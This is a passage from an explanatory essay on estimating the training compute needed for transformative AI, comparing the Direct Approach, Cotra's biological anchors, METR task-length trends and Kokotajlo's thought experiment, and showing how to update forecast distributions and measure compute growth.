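They use a scaling law, which is a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). With the central values Epoch AI uses in its later forecasting model, the law is

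L = E + 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Larger models and more data shrink the other two terms but never remove them. Taken literally, this means that no finite amount of compute gives human-level performance. Barnett's answer, in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, is that the loss only has to get close to E. The difficulty is deciding how close.

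Barnett and Besiroglu imagine a judge who reads a text and has to work out whether a scientist or a model wrote it. The smaller the model's excess loss, L − E, the less evidence each token gives the judge. For an ideal judge, halving the excess loss doubles the number of tokens needed. Human judges need more tokens, about 53 times as many according to an Epoch AI estimate based on a poll of its own staff. Another poll gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 for the number of tokens over which the model should fool a human judge. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of a typical scientific paper.

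If a human judge needs 21,000 tokens to go from even odds to 90% confidence, an ideal judge needs about 400. Moving from even odds to 90% takes ln 9, or 2.2, units of evidence, so the excess loss has to be about 2.2/400, or 0.0055. Under the scaling law, the model that reaches that loss with the least compute has about 9×10^14 parameters and trains on about 2×10^18 tokens, about seven million times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is about 10^34 FLOP.

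The result is very sensitive to the inputs. With these exponents, compute rises as roughly the 6.5th power of the number of tokens the judge needs, so a tenfold increase in tokens adds about 6.5 OOMs. Raising the exponent on data from 0.28 to 0.33, which is one standard deviation in Epoch AI's model, lowers the result by nearly three OOMs. The exponents could be wrong, because DeepMind researchers fitted the law to models trained on internet text, not scientific work, and according to *Now this is forecasting*, Epoch AI later found inconsistencies in the data the researchers had presented.

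The method gives an upper bound because it relies on what *Now this is forecasting* summarises as "indistinguishability implies competence". If experts cannot tell a model's research from a scientist's, the model can do research. The converse does not hold, because a system might do excellent research in a style that anyone would recognise as a machine's. There are also probably ways to produce good reasoning that take less compute than imitating human text token by token. The true requirement should therefore be below the estimate.

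The bound is only soft, though, because a judge who reads a paper without repeating the experiments might not spot false results, so a model could pass the test without being able to do the science. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, with one condition being that scaling laws keep holding. That seems a fair description, and it means the unadjusted numbers are unsuitable as a best guess.

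Epoch AI's forecasting model adjusts for this by multiplying each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in OOMs, by 5/7. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP is ten OOMs above 10^25, so it moves to 7.1 OOMs above, or a little over 10^32. The factor of 5/7 is a judgement about how much less compute the real route will need, and the scaling law provides no support for it.

In Epoch AI's 2023 essay, Barnett centred his own distribution near 10^32 FLOP. He lowered the Direct Approach distribution by a few OOMs, again because the original is an upper bound. As a check, he compared the result with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which he thought was plausibly about three OOMs of effective compute. His median put transformative AI a little over two such steps beyond GPT-4.

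### Comparing the estimates with the running example

The table shows the estimates adjusted to 2025 algorithms, assuming the first section's illustrative threefold efficiency gain each year, and how far each is from Grok 4's training compute.

| Estimate | Central value as stated | With 2025 algorithms | OOMs above Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3×10^34 (2020 algorithms) | 10^32 | 5.4 |
| Direct Approach, calculation above | 10^34 (2023 algorithms) | 10^33 | 6.4 |
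| Barnett | 10^32 (2023 algorithms) | 10^31 | 4.3 |
| Running example | – | 1.6×10^34 | 7.5 |

The running example is more conservative than any of these estimates. It gives a 36% chance that the first 5.4 OOMs are enough, compared with about 50% in Cotra's converted distribution. The estimates' central values are all well inside the example's 12-OOM range.

Cotra's and Barnett's estimates differ by about one OOM. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both researchers assume that developers will train something like a very large present-day network, and both chose important inputs by judgement. Barnett also knew Cotra's result when he made his estimate.

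### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), giving forecasters a measure of capability that they can compare directly with training compute. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It differs from Cotra's effective horizon, which is about feedback during training.

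*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots METR's measurements against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and fits the relation

task length ∝ (training compute)^0.694

Models trained with ten times as much compute can complete tasks that take a person about five times as long. If this trend continues, a model would need about 10^35 FLOP to complete tasks that take a person 100 years, which the post treats as a weak form of superintelligence. It would need about 10^37 FLOP for tasks that take 5,000 years, the post's threshold for a strong form.

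The fit is moderate, with an R² of 0.73. A more serious problem is that it doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of algorithmic progress, since later models usually have both more compute and better algorithms. Qwen2 72B took roughly as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but completes much longer tasks, and across all the models, release date predicts task length better than compute does. Limiting the comparison to GPT models lowers the exponent to 0.509 and gives a closer fit, but it leaves only four data points, and OpenAI was also improving its algorithms between those models.

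A compute requirement assumes fixed algorithms, so the useful comparison is between models of different sizes that share the same methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes this comparison using two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. For most of the models, the paper infers the length of task they can complete from benchmark scores instead of measuring it. The estimated exponent relating task length to compute is about 0.454, so ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks about 2.8 times as long.

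Whitfill and colleagues' data cover about four OOMs of compute, and the gains level off somewhat among the largest models. This may be partly because all the Llama 3.1 models trained on the same text, so the biggest had too little data for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, a straight line fitted better (R² rose from 0.906 to 0.949), but some of the levelling off remained. If it continues at larger scales, long tasks will take more compute than the line predicts.

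The table shows how much compute each exponent implies for tasks 100 times as long, such as tasks that take about five working months instead of one working day.

| Models compared | Exponent | Task length for 10 times the compute | OOMs for tasks 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models with estimates | 0.694 | 4.9 times | 2.9 |
| Four GPT models | 0.509 | 3.2 times | 3.9 |
| Models sharing the same algorithms | 0.454 | 2.8 times | 4.4 |

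In the running example, there is a 29% chance that transformative AI needs at most 4.4 further OOMs and a 19% chance that it needs at most 2.9. Better algorithms already account for some of the slope, so a forecaster who uses the 0.694 exponent and then adds algorithmic progress separately is counting that progress twice.

It is also unclear what length of task would be transformative. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since it could complete tasks of any length that people can. A straight line on a logarithmic scale never reaches infinity, so the forecaster has to pick a finite length. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months would be enough for AI to start seriously speeding up its own development. That is an earlier milestone than transforming the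 economy, and METR's tasks are all in software.

Task lengths given in months can be misread. A commenter on the task-length post pointed out that 2.5 months of round-the-clock hours is about a year of a person's working time. Others noted that DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had extra reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lie above the line through the GPT models. If developers keep changing how they divide compute between kinds of training, a slope fitted to older models may not hold for new ones. For now, task length is better for checking an estimate of the compute requirement than for producing one.

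### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks forecasters should give the biological anchors no weight. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that people find the comparison of FLOP more convincing only because they know less about how brains compute. In his view, averaging several anchors and widening the error bars doesn't help, because the result is still centred on numbers unrelated to the question.

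Yudkowsky's main historical example is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010 and that strong AI would follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky thinks the date depends on how fast researchers gain knowledge and on how much compute AI needs at each level of knowledge, and that Moravec could not chart either of these.

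Yudkowsky also bases his expectation of a new paradigm on past cases. In 2006, someone estimating the compute needed to reach AI by brute force might have chosen the computation of all evolution, because nobody yet knew how to get steadily better results by training larger neural networks. That estimate was far too high, and he thinks this was predictable, since researchers find methods that need less compute as they learn more. He expects them to improve on today's training in the same way. Cotra accounts for algorithmic progress by halving the requirement every two to three years, but Yudkowsky considers this much too smooth. Applied to the past, he says, it implies that the methods of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with only about 50 times as much compute.

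### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra does not assume developers will use the methods she describes. She estimates when one expensive route will become affordable. If somebody finds a cheaper route first, transformative AI will arrive earlier, and her estimate will still be an upper limit on the date. In his earlier post on Cold Takes, he had written that he thought it unlikely anyone would build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on very long tasks.

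Karnofsky used the anchors to rule out extreme views. Cotra projects that even extremely large training runs will be affordable by 2060, and researchers will have had four decades by then to solve other problems. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50% and had trouble seeing how anyone could defend a figure below 25% or above 75%. For 2036, he thought the defensible range was 10% to 50%.

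This argument assumes that the expensive approach would work. Yudkowsky doubted it, suspecting that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. If so, no affordable amount of compute would be enough with those methods, and the argument sets no upper limit. Karnofsky thought that something not too different from GPT probably would work, given enough compute and decades of further innovation. We can't resolve this central disagreement with evidence from biology.

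Karnofsky's reply also defends a narrower claim than Cotra's. Cotra expected her model to err in both directions but treated its results as a rough central estimate. Yudkowsky's criticism applies more to that use of the anchors than to Karnofsky's.

They disagree about Moravec too. Karnofsky thinks Moravec's prediction of 2010 to 2020 was impressive for 1988 if transformative AI arrives around the middle of this century, since most people at the time would have said it was nowhere in sight. An error of a few decades is serious for someone who wants a date, but not for someone deciding whether to take the subject seriously.

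### What events have favoured

In his 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds that both sides got something right. AI has kept improving through larger training runs and better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed, and the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. The biggest surprise was a jump in the length of tasks AI could complete around 2024, when developers began letting models do more computation before answering, but Alexander considers it too small to count as a new paradigm. Models have also gone well beyond the level where Yudkowsky expected them to stall, which strengthens Karnofsky's case that the expensive approach works.

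But Yudkowsky was right to expect transformative AI earlier than Cotra did. He reasoned that either deep learning would succeed soon or researchers would have time to find something better. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding. Alexander does not attribute Cotra's late dates to her anchors. He says the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and a forecast using only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same result.

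Alexander also argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet have not transformed the world. He confuses the length of a task with the length of feedback in training. If a model that learned mainly by predicting the next token can complete tasks lasting hours, then short-horizon training is more useful than Cotra feared, and the short-horizon anchor should get more weight.

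The success of scaling is good evidence that compute is a sensible quantity to forecast with, but much weaker evidence for any particular requirement. Progress so far would look about the same whether transformative AI needed 10^30 FLOP or 10^36, because both are far more compute than developers have used to train any model. Alexander says that the anchors' apparent success may have been luck. A forecaster persuaded by Cotra's arguments has reason to put more probability near the middle of the 12-OOM range, but not to discard the ends.

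## Adjusting the distribution at its upper and lower ends

Forecasters can adjust both ends of a distribution over the training compute that transformative AI would require. If some enormous amount of compute would almost certainly be enough, they can assign less probability to any higher requirement. They can also assign less probability to amounts that developers have already used to train models, since transformative AI has not followed.

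### A trillion times more compute

Daniel Kokotajlo used a thought experiment to examine the upper end of the distribution in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). In it, computers suddenly become 12 orders of magnitude faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, and researchers have until the end of 2020 to build what they can with the ideas of that period. In reality, AlphaStar and GPT-3 each took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train, so the largest projects in the imagined world get 10^35 FLOP.

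One of Kokotajlo's five projects, OmegaStar, enlarges AlphaStar by seven OOMs, to the size of a human brain. He estimates a model this big would need at most 10^30 FLOP to match AlphaStar at StarCraft. Giving it the same amount of training on each of the 30,000 games in the Steam store would take 3×10^34 FLOP, which he rounds down to 10^34, a tenth of the budget. Developers could use the rest to train it to predict text, hidden parts of images and later moments of videos. He hopes such a large model would learn general skills that carry over between games, instead of learning each game separately.

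Another project, Amp(GPT-7), starts with a language model with 10^17 parameters, trained on 10^17 data points of text, audio and video. Training takes 6×10^34 FLOP, at six FLOP per parameter per data point. Developers then build programs out of calls to the model. Some calls split a task into parts, others do the parts, and others combine the results. A fact-checking program, for example, would pick out the claims in a text, write a search query for each and compare the results with the claims. The developers make 50,000 elaborate programs of this kind, run each for 100 million calls, copy the best with variations, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. Kokotajlo puts this at about 10^35 FLOP, but that figure holds only if each call processes a single token. Real calls would process many more, so the same compute would cover far fewer generations.

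The other three projects rerun evolution in a virtual world, search for engineering designs using very detailed simulations, and simulate ten billion variants of a human brain for a year each. By Cotra's estimate, rerunning evolution would exceed the compute budget by six OOMs, so the designers would have to be a million times more efficient than natural selection. Kokotajlo suggests breeding the creatures directly for intelligence and starting with animals that already have large brains.

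### How much probability lies below 10^35 FLOP?

Kokotajlo then asks how likely transformative AI would be in this world by the end of 2020. Developers there have enough compute if the requirement with 2020 algorithms is 10^35 FLOP or less, so the probability is roughly the share of the requirement distribution at or below 10^35. It is not exact because developers with enough compute might still fail to use it well in five years, but Kokotajlo asks readers to set such obstacles aside.

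Cotra's median is close to 10^35, so her answer is about 50%. Kokotajlo's answer is 90%. His reasoning alone would put it at 99%, but he lowers it to allow for unknown problems and for people who disagree. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is equivalent to about 4×10^32 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. That is 5.9 OOMs above Grok 4, so the running example implies 39%.

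A reviewer commenting later under *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* praises the question but finds the projects unconvincing, because Kokotajlo describes their inputs and leaves the reader to imagine the results. For example, he never explains what 50,000 generations of programs would achieve that 1,600 would not. The reviewer points out that developers could have tried a small version of Amp with GPT-3, on a budget similar to that of GPT-3's training, but nobody had. Kokotajlo replied that he had left out the supporting arguments mainly for lack of time and space, and partly because he was wary of publishing persuasive designs for AGI. He had hoped critics would explain why a particular design would fail.

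The reviewer is right that the sketches alone don't justify 90%. But Amp looks less fanciful now than it did in 2021, since developers have built useful agents from language models that call tools and divide up tasks. Those models were trained with about eight OOMs less compute than GPT-7 would take.

### From 12 OOMs to six

Nobody will have 10^35 FLOP soon, so the thought experiment affects near-term forecasts only if it is also evidence about what smaller amounts could do. *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, which appeared a few weeks after the post, questions whether it is. One reviewer compared Kokotajlo's argument to a plan for making something with a trillion dollars, which gives no reason to think that a million would be enough.

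Kokotajlo replied that someone who becomes confident that 12 OOMs are enough has to move probability from higher levels to lower ones. He gave the example of guessing how much steel a local bridge will need, knowing only that it is between 100 tons and a billion tons. You then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. This rules out the highest amounts and should make you more confident in a few hundred tons, as well as in amounts just below the record.

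Another participant in the discussion used two coins to show how this can go wrong. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second coin is heads and 3 when it is tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 50%, 25% and 25%. Seeing heads on the second coin rules out a 3 and moves its 25% to 2, while the chance of scoring 1 stays at 50%. Similarly, a forecaster might think that transformative AI within three OOMs would take some surprising discovery. Evidence that brute force works at 10^35 FLOP barely changes the chance of that discovery, so most of the probability it frees should go to the levels between three OOMs and 10^35 FLOP.

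Kokotajlo accepted that his post did not show how to distribute the probability below 12 OOMs, but he argued that a distribution with 80% on the first 12 OOMs and only 20% on the first six has to drop sharply near 12. It puts 60% on the six OOMs in between, an average of 10% each, and leaves only 20% for everything higher. He asked why anyone would think a requirement of 11 OOMs so much more likely than one of 13.

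The table shows four ways to distribute 80% of the probability over the first 12 OOMs. In all but the top row, the remaining 20% is spread evenly over the next 12.

| Shape of the distribution | First 3 OOMs | First 6 OOMs | 12th OOM | 13th OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily to zero near 22 OOMs | 26% | 48% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Even up to 12 OOMs | 20% | 40% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Rises steadily up to 12 OOMs | 5% | 20% | 12.8% | 1.7% |
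| 10% on the first nine OOMs, 70% on the next three | 3% | 7% | 23.3% | 1.7% |

Four forecasters with these distributions would all answer 80% to Kokotajlo's question, but the probabilities they assign to the next three OOMs differ by a factor of eight. Whether "12 OOMs would be enough" implies short timelines therefore depends on how smoothly they spread the probability across OOMs.

Kokotajlo's argument about shape works well against the bottom row, since it is hard to see what could justify so much confidence in three particular OOMs. It works less well against the steadily rising distribution. He suggested that someone with 80% for 12 OOMs should have at least 50% for nine and about 25% for six, which is closer to the rising distribution than to the even one. The even spread also drops from 6.7% to 1.7% at 12 OOMs, but this drop simplifies the calculation and has little significance.

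### Removing levels that have failed

At the lower end, the basic correction is simple. The forecaster sets the probability of every failed level to zero, which is called truncation. What remains adds up to less than 100%, so the forecaster divides each part by the remaining total, which is called renormalisation. If T is the highest level tried without success and R is the requirement, then for any band of compute above T,

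P(R in the band, given R > T) = P(R in the band) / P(R > T)

Suppose the frontier in the running example advances three OOMs, from 5×10^26 to 5×10^29 FLOP, without producing transformative AI. Those three OOMs held 20% of the probability. The remaining 80% consists of 60 percentage points on the nine OOMs still ahead and 20 points beyond them. Dividing both by 0.8 gives 75% and 25%. The probability that the requirement lies within the original range has fallen from 80% to 75%, but it is now spread over nine OOMs instead of twelve, so the probability for each remaining OOM has risen from 6.7% to 8.3%.

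The bell curve described earlier puts 2% of its probability on levels of training compute that developers have already passed, and removing that 2% changes almost nothing. Three more OOMs without transformative AI would change the forecast more. The next three OOMs would then have a 31% chance of producing it under the bell curve and 25% under the even spread, because the frontier would be approaching the bell curve's peak.

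Forecasters can apply the same arithmetic to years to check whether they believe their own numbers. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 50% by 2040. A commenter pointed out that if it has not arrived by 2036, these figures imply a 23% chance (15/65) that it arrives in the next four years. The commenter thought this was rather high. Anyone who agrees should change the original forecast now.

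### How much to remove

Cotra took AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP as the level that developers had clearly tried by 2020, and gave no weight to anything below it. She also reduced the weight on untried levels up to 10^27 FLOP, based on an "efficient markets" argument. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and many companies could have paid for a run costing $30 million to $1 billion. If that were enough to train a model that could add hundreds of trillions of dollars a year to the economy, some company would probably have noticed and done it. She also thought it unlikely that world growth would jump from 3% to 30% a year without passing through intermediate rates.

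The correction removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of any other anchor's. Cotra renormalised each anchor's distribution, but she also treated the loss as evidence against the anchor. Renormalising alone would discard much of that evidence. For example, suppose a forecaster gives the lifetime anchor 10%, the short-horizon anchor 20% and everything else 70%, and the correction removes 30% and 10% of the first two anchors' distributions. Their weights should fall to 7.4% and 18.9%. Cotra made this adjustment by judgement when she gave the lifetime anchor 5%.

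The efficient-markets argument assumes that companies can tell in advance what a larger model could do. Cotra didn't think markets were fully efficient, and later events suggest that companies' caution in 2020 was weak evidence of what larger models could do. Within five years, xAI spent nearly 500 times AlphaStar's cost on Grok 4. Developers have now tried most of the range up to 10^27, so forecasters no longer need to infer much from companies' reluctance to spend.

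Epoch AI made a similar correction to its Direct Approach distribution in 2023, when the largest training run used about 10^25 FLOP. It did not remove everything below that level. Instead, it assumed that transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year, and that this chance grows as the largest run, C, gets closer to the requirement, R. The probability that it fails to arrive in t years is

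e^(−t·(C/R)^0.3)

When C equals R, a year still has a 37% chance of passing without success. Epoch AI applied this to eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. For a requirement of 10^25 FLOP, the exponents for these three periods add up to about 1.53, and e^−1.53 is 0.22, so that requirement keeps 22% of its original weight. The table compares this with Cotra's correction, in which the share of weight kept rises steadily with each OOM from 10^23 to 10^27.

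| Compute requirement (FLOP) | Weight kept by Cotra | Weight kept by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 10^24 | 25% | 5% |
| 10^25 | 50% | 22% |
| 10^26 | 75% | 46% |
| 10^27 | 100% | 68% |
| 10^28 | 100% | 82% |
| 10^30 | 100% | 95% |

These weights apply before renormalisation, and the two columns assume algorithms from different years. Epoch AI's correction reaches further up the scale because its formula allows transformative AI to arrive with less compute than the stated requirement. Epoch AI chose the exponent of 0.3 to set how gradual the correction is, and did not fit it to data.

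### What counts as trying a level

A gradual correction makes sense partly because economic effects take time to appear. This year's growth statistics would barely reflect a model that finished training last month. In the running example, suppose developers have fully tested the first two of the three OOMs, but a sufficient model in the third would have had only an even chance of producing visible effects by now. The forecaster should then remove half of the third OOM's probability. After renormalising, that OOM keeps 4%, each of the nine above it has 8%, and the chance of success within the range is 76%. This is close to the result of the full correction, so a lag of a year or two matters little unless the frontier is moving very fast.

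Developers can also use compute inefficiently. Cotra's report assumed that a model's data needs grow more slowly than its number of parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla research later showed that the two should grow in proportion, as her 2022 update notes. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens. A smaller model trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with a fifth of the compute, according to the scaling law used in the Direct Approach. Training GPT-3 therefore tested a compute level about 0.7 OOMs lower than its FLOP count.

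A new flagship model doesn't always test a new level of training compute, either. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), GPT-5 probably did not use a substantially better pretrained model than its predecessors. If so, disappointment with GPT-5 was only weak evidence about what a much larger pretraining run would have achieved. Even if a company can afford 10^27 FLOP, we have no evidence that this is too little for transformative AI until someone makes a serious attempt with that much compute and fails.

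Old algorithms can weaken a test much more. AlphaStar's developers used 10^23 FLOP in 2019 to train a program that plays one game, which shows little about what a general model could do with the same compute. Even if they had trained a general model, they would have used 2019 methods. According to Astral Codex Ten, algorithmic efficiency grew by about 200% a year, rather than the 30% Cotra had assumed. At 200%, a run of 10^23 FLOP in 2019 was equivalent to only about 1.4×10^20 FLOP with 2025 algorithms, compared with 2×10^22 at 30%. A forecaster whose distribution assumes current algorithms should therefore convert old runs to their current equivalents before removing any probability.

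The same conversion makes recent runs count for more in a distribution that assumes 2020 algorithms. At threefold progress a year, Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in 2025 is equivalent to about 1.2×10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, roughly six OOMs above AlphaStar. By this measure, developers have already covered half of Kokotajlo's 12 OOMs. If his 90% probability had been spread evenly over the 12, the lack of transformative AI so far would lower it to 82% and raise the probability for each remaining OOM from 7.5% to 14%. A 50% probability spread the same way would fall to 33%. These figures probably overstate how much of the range developers have tested, because some efficiency gains, such as those from distillation, help little at the frontier.

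### Partial success

Truncation uses only the fact that transformative AI has not arrived, so it raises the probability of a requirement one OOM above the frontier by the same factor as a requirement ten OOMs above it. The capabilities of the largest models are better evidence about the distance. AI systems have now solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which specialists had worked on for decades. That would be surprising if transformative AI needed a trillion times more compute than today's models, and less so if it needed a hundred times more.

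To use this evidence, the forecaster multiplies each band's probability by the chance of seeing such results if the requirement were in that band, then renormalises. The table shows this calculation for the running example, with invented chances in the third column.

| OOMs above the frontier | Before | Chance of such results | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 20% | 50% | 33% |
| 3 to 6 | 20% | 40% | 27% |
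| 6 to 9 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 9 to 12 | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Beyond 12 | 20% | 10% | 7% |

With these numbers, the median falls from 7.5 OOMs above the frontier to 4.9. This shift depends on the third column. If the chance of such results were the same in every row, the distribution would not change, and there is some reason to think it might be. Computers can check proofs, so developers can train models on mathematics with automatic grading and let them make many attempts, which isn't possible for most jobs. Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 turned out to be weak evidence about the distance to transformative AI, even though chess, too, had once looked like a test of general intelligence. The mathematical results are stronger evidence than Deep Blue was, because general-purpose models that also write software and answer everyday questions produced many of them. Still,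 since nobody has measured the chances in the third column, the running example keeps its even spread.

Success across a wide range of work would be more informative. Davidson estimates that going from AI that could do 20% of jobs to AI that could do all of them would take one to nine OOMs more effective compute, most likely around four, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. One argument for a small gap is that the brains of more and less able people differ by less than an OOM. One argument for a larger gap is that this looks like a bigger step than going from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about two OOMs. If AI could do 20% of jobs at today's frontier, a forecaster who accepted Davidson's estimate would put all the probability between one and nine OOMs above that frontier. The running example puts 53% in that range.

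Some forecasters already revise their forecasts in response to partial success. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) treats AI's greater usefulness in AI research as a sign that later milestones are closer, as well as a cause of faster progress.

To avoid counting algorithmic progress twice, a forecaster who has already raised the estimate of the frontier's effective compute to reflect better algorithms should lower the compute requirement only if models do better than expected at that level.

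## Measuring growth in physical training compute

In the running example, each OOM above the frontier holds 6.7% of the probability, so the forecast depends on how many OOMs developers cover in a year. Some come from better algorithms, and the rest come from physical compute, meaning more chips, faster chips and longer training runs.

To turn two training runs into a speed, divide the number of OOMs between them by the number of years:

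speed = log10(C₂/C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The same logarithm converts a yearly growth factor to OOMs a year. Fourfold growth is 0.60 OOMs a year, fivefold is 0.70 and doubling is 0.30. Dividing 3.6 by a doubling time in months also gives OOMs a year. The table applies the formula to some of the models listed in the first section, using their release dates.

| Interval | Increase in training compute | Years | OOMs per year | Factor per year |
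|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 70 times | 2.8 | 0.66 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 3 times | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 24 times | 2.3 | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 1,700 times | 5.1 | 0.63 | 4.3 |

The measured growth rate depends heavily on which models are used as endpoints. Someone who followed only OpenAI's models would have concluded in February 2025 that the growth rate had fallen by more than half. xAI released Grok 4 a little over four months later, and the growth rate measured from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was back near its old level.

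Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting a trend to the five largest models at a time. Its dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.70 OOMs a year. At that rate compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold over the whole period. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, or 0.60 to 0.78 OOMs. Five years of growth would cover 3.0 OOMs at the lower rate, which contain 20% of the running example's probability, and 3.9 OOMs at the higher rate, which contain 26%.

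### Breaking the growth down

A growth rate is easier to judge when one knows what produces it. One way to divide it up follows the money:

training FLOP = hardware spending × FLOP/s per dollar × length of run

Hardware spending here means the purchase price of the chips used in the training run. Published figures usually give the cost of the run instead, which already rises with the run's length because developers pay for chip time. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 gives growth of 2.5 times a year in the value of the chips. Epoch AI also estimates that, since 2023, each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year.

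| Factor | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chips in the run | 2.5 times | 0.40 |
| FLOP/s per dollar | 1.49 times | 0.17 |
| Length of run | 1.4 times | 0.15 |
| Product | 5.2 times | 0.72 |

The product is very close to the measured fivefold growth, partly by luck, since the figures cover different years and price-performance moves in jumps. Price-performance barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 and then by 1.4 would give 7.3, but it would count the length of the run twice.

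The other way follows the chips:

training FLOP = chips produced × share used in the run × FLOP/s per chip × time

The calculation has to use the speed per chip that developers actually achieve, which is well below the maximum that manufacturers advertise. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer cites. That is about 2×10^11 chip-seconds, so the estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP implies a speed of 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. The Grok 4 run used 8.9×10^11 chip-seconds at an average of 5.6×10^14 FLOP/s per chip. Chip time therefore accounts for 0.64 of the 1.38 OOMs between the two models, and speed per chip accounts for 0.74.

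The 5.5-fold gain in speed looks high. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the H100s in use in 2025 were about three times as good as A100s. The rest would have to come from better use of the chips, lower-precision arithmetic or errors in the estimates.

A forecaster can estimate how fast the largest run's share of the world's AI chips must grow by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in the other factors. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which covers both their number and their speed, has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If runs also lengthen 1.4-fold a year, fivefold annual growth in training compute requires the largest run's share to grow about 1.4-fold a year, which can't continue indefinitely.

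### World capacity, a developer's chips and the largest run

Growth in chip sales has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the success of ChatGPT. The table compares recent growth in several quantities that people often confuse.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 times | 0.70 |
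| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2023 | About 6 times | 0.78 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times | 0.40 |
| World AI computing capacity | One recent year | 2.6 times | 0.41 |
| Record capacity of a single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 0.52 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 2023 to 2026 | 4 times | 0.60 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | Recent trend | 3 times | 0.48 |

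The figures for world capacity and the two companies come from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The data-centre figure comes from converting the seven-month doubling time in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

A developer's stock of compute can grow faster than the world's as long as its share keeps rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. If each dollar also buys 49% more performance every year, fourfold annual growth in spending means roughly sixfold growth in compute, or 0.78 OOMs. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 4.5-fold growth, or 0.65 OOMs. Both companies still have room to increase their share, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Once the leading developers use most of it, Epoch AI expects their growth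 to depend much more directly on how fast manufacturers make chips.

A developer's largest training run can grow faster or slower than its stock of chips, because the developer also uses those chips for other work. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments and the rest for final training runs and serving users. If a developer triples its stock but cuts the share in its largest run from 30% to 10%, the run doesn't grow. If it raises the share back to 30% the next year, the run triples without any new chips.

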